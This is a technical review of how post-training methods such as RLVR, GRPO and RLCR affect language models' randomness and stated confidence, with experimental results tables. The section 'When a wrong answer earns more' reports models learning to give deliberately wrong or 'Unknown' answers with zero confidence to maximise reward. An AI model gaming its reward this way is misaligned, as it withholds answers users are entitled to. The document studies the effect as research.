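In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The base models answered 7 most often, but their answers were spread fairly evenly. The post-trained versions were at least roughly ten times further from uniform on a chi-squared measure. Meta's own post-trained version answered 7 most of the time.

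When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one reply, the base models' sequences most often included three repeats, as truly random sequences do. Every post-trained version most often gave ten different numbers, which happens by chance in about one of every 650 sequences.

They also had the models play hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, against an opponent that knew the model's probabilities and always searched the likeliest place. A player that chose each place with equal probability would win 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5%, and its post-trained versions won between 31% and 53%.

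Gu and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning, asked for a uniform choice from 0 to 9, and directly read the probabilities for the first token of the answer. The last column gives the total variation distance from the uniform distribution.

| Model | Highest probability on one digit | Probability on the wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-7B-Base | 13.6% | 11% |
| OLMo3-7B-Think | 69.4% | 65% |
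| Qwen3-8B-Base | 13.5% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 77% |

The models in each pair share the same pretraining, so the difference must come from post-training or from the prompt format, which differs between base and chat models. The format is unlikely to explain gaps this large, but these comparisons don't show which stage of post-training is responsible. Of the four post-trained versions in West and Potts's test, the one with only supervised fine-tuning was closest to uniform. It was still much further from uniform than the base model, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause. Models that sample badly can still describe the odds correctly, so showing that a model is overconfident requires evidence about its stated confidence, not just a narrow choice of numbers.

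### Rewards for correct answers only

Developers train many reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem with a known solution and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model trains this way on an event with a 70% chance of happening, and names that outcome with probability q. Its average reward is

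0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a model that always answers heads earns an average reward of 0.70, while one that matches the odds earns only 0.58. The log loss used in pretraining is lowest when q, the model's probability of answering heads, is 70%, because it scores the whole distribution. RLVR scores a single answer drawn from that distribution, so the average reward is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer, even if that answer is only slightly likelier. For a fair coin, the average reward is 0.5 whatever q is, so if earlier training has left a model answering heads 85% of the time, RLVR does nothing to correct it.

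*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, unless training also rewards variety, every optimal policy puts all its probability on one complete response. The proof shows only that such a policy is among the best. If a problem has two correct responses, a model that alternates between them also earns the full reward. RLVR therefore allows a model to collapse onto one response but requires it only when one answer is more likely to be right than any other, as in the 70% example.

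The reward in RLVR also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so better accuracy did not account for all of the added confidence.

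### Dividing by the spread of the group

Ma and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training reasoning models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. GRPO then gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where r_i is its reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

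With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards doesn't change the aim of training. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO still maximises a quantity that rises with the probability of a correct answer. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that the division does change the aim when a model forecasts chance events. In the paper's task, the model reads a question and states the probability that the answer is yes. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, so honest forecasts should earn the most on average.

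Suppose the true probability is 70% and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 80%.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | Advantage of 80%, no division | Advantage of 80%, with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | −0.357 | −0.223 | +0.067 | +1 |
| No | 30% | −1.204 | −1.609 | −0.203 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.611 | −0.639 | −0.014 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the 80% forecast scores slightly worse on average than the 70% forecast, as it should. In a group of two, the division gives the better-scoring forecast +1 and the other −1, however small the gap, so only how often each forecast scores better matters. The higher forecast scores better whenever the answer is yes, which is 70% of the time. A forecast of 99% would beat one of 70% just as often.

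Larger groups behave similarly. *AlphaBet* shows that, in a large group, the division moves forecasts towards a distorted target. To find it, divide each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards that outcome produces, then rescale the results to add up to 1. If the forecasts cluster closely around m and ε is negligible, this simplifies to

target odds = true odds × odds at m

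for both the logarithmic and the Brier score. When the true probability is 70% and the forecasts are already around 70%, the target is 84%. Once they reach 84%, it is 93%, so they keep moving towards certainty. For a fair coin, the true odds are 1, so the target is whatever the model already forecasts. A model that starts at 80% heads has no incentive to return to 50%.

Bereket and Leskovec tested this on synthetic data and on gene experiments. The synthetic questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own random chance of a yes. A minimal model chose a forecast from 1% to 99% for each category. In the gene experiments, Qwen3-4B forecast whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. They measured expected calibration error by sorting forecasts into bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. PPO and RLOO,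 two other reinforcement learning algorithms, do not divide by the group's standard deviation.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |

The categories' true probabilities were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so rounding every forecast to 1% or 99% would produce an expected error of about 0.24, almost exactly GRPO's result. Accuracy barely changed because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not notice the problem.

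The AlphaBet researchers found the same pattern on real news events, which often had more than two possible outcomes. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model, GLM-4.5-Air, with and without the division. With the division, the Brier and logarithmic scores steadily worsened during training, while accuracy stayed about the same. Under their formula, the division can flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes when there are more than two, but in these runs it made forecasts too extreme.

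Removing the division also helps on factual questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that this change raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score for expressing its uncertainty faithfully by 0.06.

### Learning from single outcomes

Removing the division corrects a bias, but the outcomes are still noisy. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, then in seven cases out of ten a forecast of 70% earns a lower reward than a forecast of 100%. The 70% forecast earns a higher reward only on average, so a model needs many examples to learn it.

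Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of this noise by training three versions of a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first version trained on the correct answers. For the second, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and gave the model only a random outcome, 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The third was rewarded only for correct formatting. After 512 examples, the first version gave the correct answer to about 75% of the problems, the second to 65% and the third to 67.5%, so training on single random outcomes was no better than training with no information about the answers.

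When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, the models ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Training on prediction-market prices, which estimate each event's probability, worked much better.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that these experiments used GRPO with the division, which weakens the results based on outcomes. The division usually pushes forecasts towards the extremes, so it can't easily explain forecasts of 50%. Bereket and Leskovec obtained calibrated forecasts from single outcomes, with more data and without the division, so these results don't show that single outcomes are useless. Market prices provide a cleaner signal, but most chance events don't have a market.

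### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The first term is the RLVR reward, and the second is a Brier penalty. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

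p² − (q − p)².

The second part disappears when the model states its true chance of being right. The first part grows with p, so the model still earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. On a fair coin, calling heads earns an average reward of 0.25 at 50% confidence, 0.09 at 90%, and 0 at 100%.

RLCR changes the confidence a model should state, but the answer with the highest expected reward is still the most likely one. If one of two outcomes has a 70% chance, a model that always names it with 70% confidence gets an average reward of 0.49. A model that names each outcome as often as it occurs, with the correct confidence each time, gets 0.37. RLCR therefore rewards good forecasts of chance events but does not teach a model to produce random draws.

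Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked information it needed to answer. The table compares results on the same type of question with both paragraphs included, and on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
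|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model was badly overconfident when asked to state a percentage, which shows that a model with calibrated answer frequencies can still state miscalibrated percentages. RLVR lowered the calibration error on the trained task, but only because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. RLVR made calibration worse on the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed.

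RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one point. Most of the gain came from the reward. Prompting the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that analysis.

The improvement carried over only partly to other tasks, where the error was still large at 0.21. On some of these tasks, when the trained model attempted the same question several times, it gave incompatible answers with confidences that added up to more than 100%. The gain was also smaller with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, whose error on the trained task was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with RLVR.

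### When a wrong answer earns more

The choice of penalty matters because some combinations of reward and penalty favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that gives an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and receives a reward of 0. If an honest attempt receives less than 0 on average, the model gets a higher reward by giving the wrong answer.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared such rewards on small models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 3B on questions like those Damani and colleagues used. The second column gives the average reward for predicting a fair coin flip with 50% confidence.

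| Reward | Fair coin | An attempt pays if the chance of being right is above | Accuracy: easy | Accuracy: medium | Accuracy: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.50 | 0% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 0.25 | 0% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 0 | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness − log penalty | −0.19 | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

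Doubling the Brier penalty more than halved accuracy on hard questions but lowered it by less than a sixth on easy ones. The model had learned to give up on the questions it was least likely to answer correctly, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. With either penalty alone and no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero.

Under the log penalty, a model does best by declining to predict a fair coin flip, which is sensible if the user wants a definite answer. But the same reward favors declining a question the model would get right 60% of the time, and it discourages giving the odds in both cases.

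Damani and colleagues saw this in an experiment on pure chance. Each prompt gave the model at most five draws from a source with five possible outcomes and unknown probabilities. The model had to predict the next draw or give an invalid answer of −1. With the log penalty, it answered −1 with zero confidence almost every time. With RLCR, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with a calibration error of 0.02. This accuracy is close to the limit, which is about 33% if every set of probabilities is equally likely.

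This is good evidence that RLCR works when a model trains directly on chance events. It doesn't show that the model adjusted its confidence to the number of draws it had seen. Always stating 34% would give a Brier score of 0.226, barely worse than the model's 0.22.

### Separating reasoning from confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in a single reward makes them compete. They prove that when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is correct, the update that most improves accuracy partly opposes the one that most improves calibration.

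Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization gives the reasoning and the stated confidence separate rewards, and each reward affects only its own tokens. The confidence reward depends partly on the share of correct answers among those sampled for the same question, which is a steadier signal than whether a single answer is correct. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method reduced Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching GRPO's accuracy. RLCR's accuracy was 4.3 points lower.

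The group's share of correct answers is informative in mathematics because some attempts succeed and others fail. It would not help with a chance event that has only one recorded outcome. If every response in the group predicts that a coin will land heads, the share is either 0 or 1.

Tan and colleagues also point out that Ma and colleagues base their confidence reward on the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, which is not a proper scoring rule. If every response names an outcome with a 70% chance and states confidence q, the average difference is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, which is smallest at q = 100% rather than 70%. A method that reduces overconfidence in mathematics could therefore increase it on chance events.

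*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) instead extends RLCR with a second confidence score, for the reasoning. It adds a penalty for any gap between the two scores when the answer is right, and for high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Lee and Lee trained two models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects, including general knowledge.

| Training | Calibration error on other subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | Calibration error on other subjects, Qwen3-8B |
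|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| RLVR | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 0.16 | 0.17 |

RL-ARC had the lowest error, but its extra penalty can distort forecasts of chance events. Sound reasoning about a coin still leads to a wrong call half the time, and the penalty counts each wrong call as a reasoning failure. If both parts of the penalty had a weight of 1, the best confidence to state for a fair coin would be 40%. Smaller weights would bring that figure closer to 50%.

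### Training for several answers at once

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to list several different answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average Brier penalty. When only one answer can be right, the format also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 100%.

Asking for several answers with confidences suits chance events better than asking for a single answer. If a model lists both heads and tails for a fair coin, one is always right, so the correctness part of the reward is always 1 and only the confidences matter. Giving each outcome 50% earns 0.75 every time, while giving one 90% and the other 10% earns 0.59 on average. The model therefore earns the most by reporting the coin's true probabilities.

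Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on medical diagnosis, questions with missing paragraphs, and programming, but did not test it on coin flips. For diagnosis, the model trained with multi-answer RLVR gave lists of three answers that contained 0.79 correct answers on average. Three separate attempts by an ordinary RLVR model contained 0.62 and used nearly twice as many tokens. For a patient with fever who was coughing up blood, a model trained with multi-answer RLCR gave tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30% in one reply.

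For diagnosis, though, the first answer on the list was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a single attempt by the ordinary model. For programming, the first answer's accuracy rose from 29% to 49%.

### From answerable questions to chance events

Nearly all training for stated confidence uses questions that have a correct answer. Damani and colleagues note that their theorem does not distinguish between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. This is an advantage in theory, because the best confidence is the probability of being right, whatever the source of the uncertainty. But the theorem describes the best possible policy, and a model trained only on mathematics or trivia may instead learn a shortcut that works only on those subjects.

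One such shortcut would be to base confidence on how smoothly the reasoning went. In mathematics, a short derivation with no doubtful steps usually leads to a correct answer. The reasoning about a fair coin is also short and free of errors, but the predicted outcome is wrong half the time. A model that relied on this cue would be overconfident about the least predictable events. However, most models already encode the fact that a fair coin has even odds, and training that rewards calibrated confidence may be enough to make them use it.

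None of these studies trained a model only on answerable questions and then measured its confidence about coins or dice. Their tests on other tasks also used questions with correct answers. Errors of 0.16 or more remained, which suggests that even generalizing to other answerable tasks is difficult.

Training on uncertain events has more direct support. AlphaBet trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 prediction-market events, using a Brier reward and no division. On later events from a separate benchmark, FutureX, the model's Brier score (summed over all outcomes) fell from 0.612 to 0.528. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.680.

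Part of the gain came from better searching, but the trained model still scored about 0.06 better than the original when both received identical news articles for events from the main benchmark. With no articles, it scored 0.035 better, which suggests it had also learned to make more sensible forecasts when it had little information. But these events mix chance with missing knowledge, so the scores don't measure how well the model handles each one separately.

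Researchers could easily test whether RLCR training on factual questions carries over to random events. They could take a model trained with RLCR only on factual questions and ask it to predict flips of coins with stated biases, then of coins whose bias it has to infer from earlier flips. If the training carried over, the model would give heads a 50% probability for a fair coin and about 70% for a coin that had landed heads in 70 of 100 flips. Including a strictly alternating sequence, which is predictable, would show whether the model had only learned to be less confident about everything.
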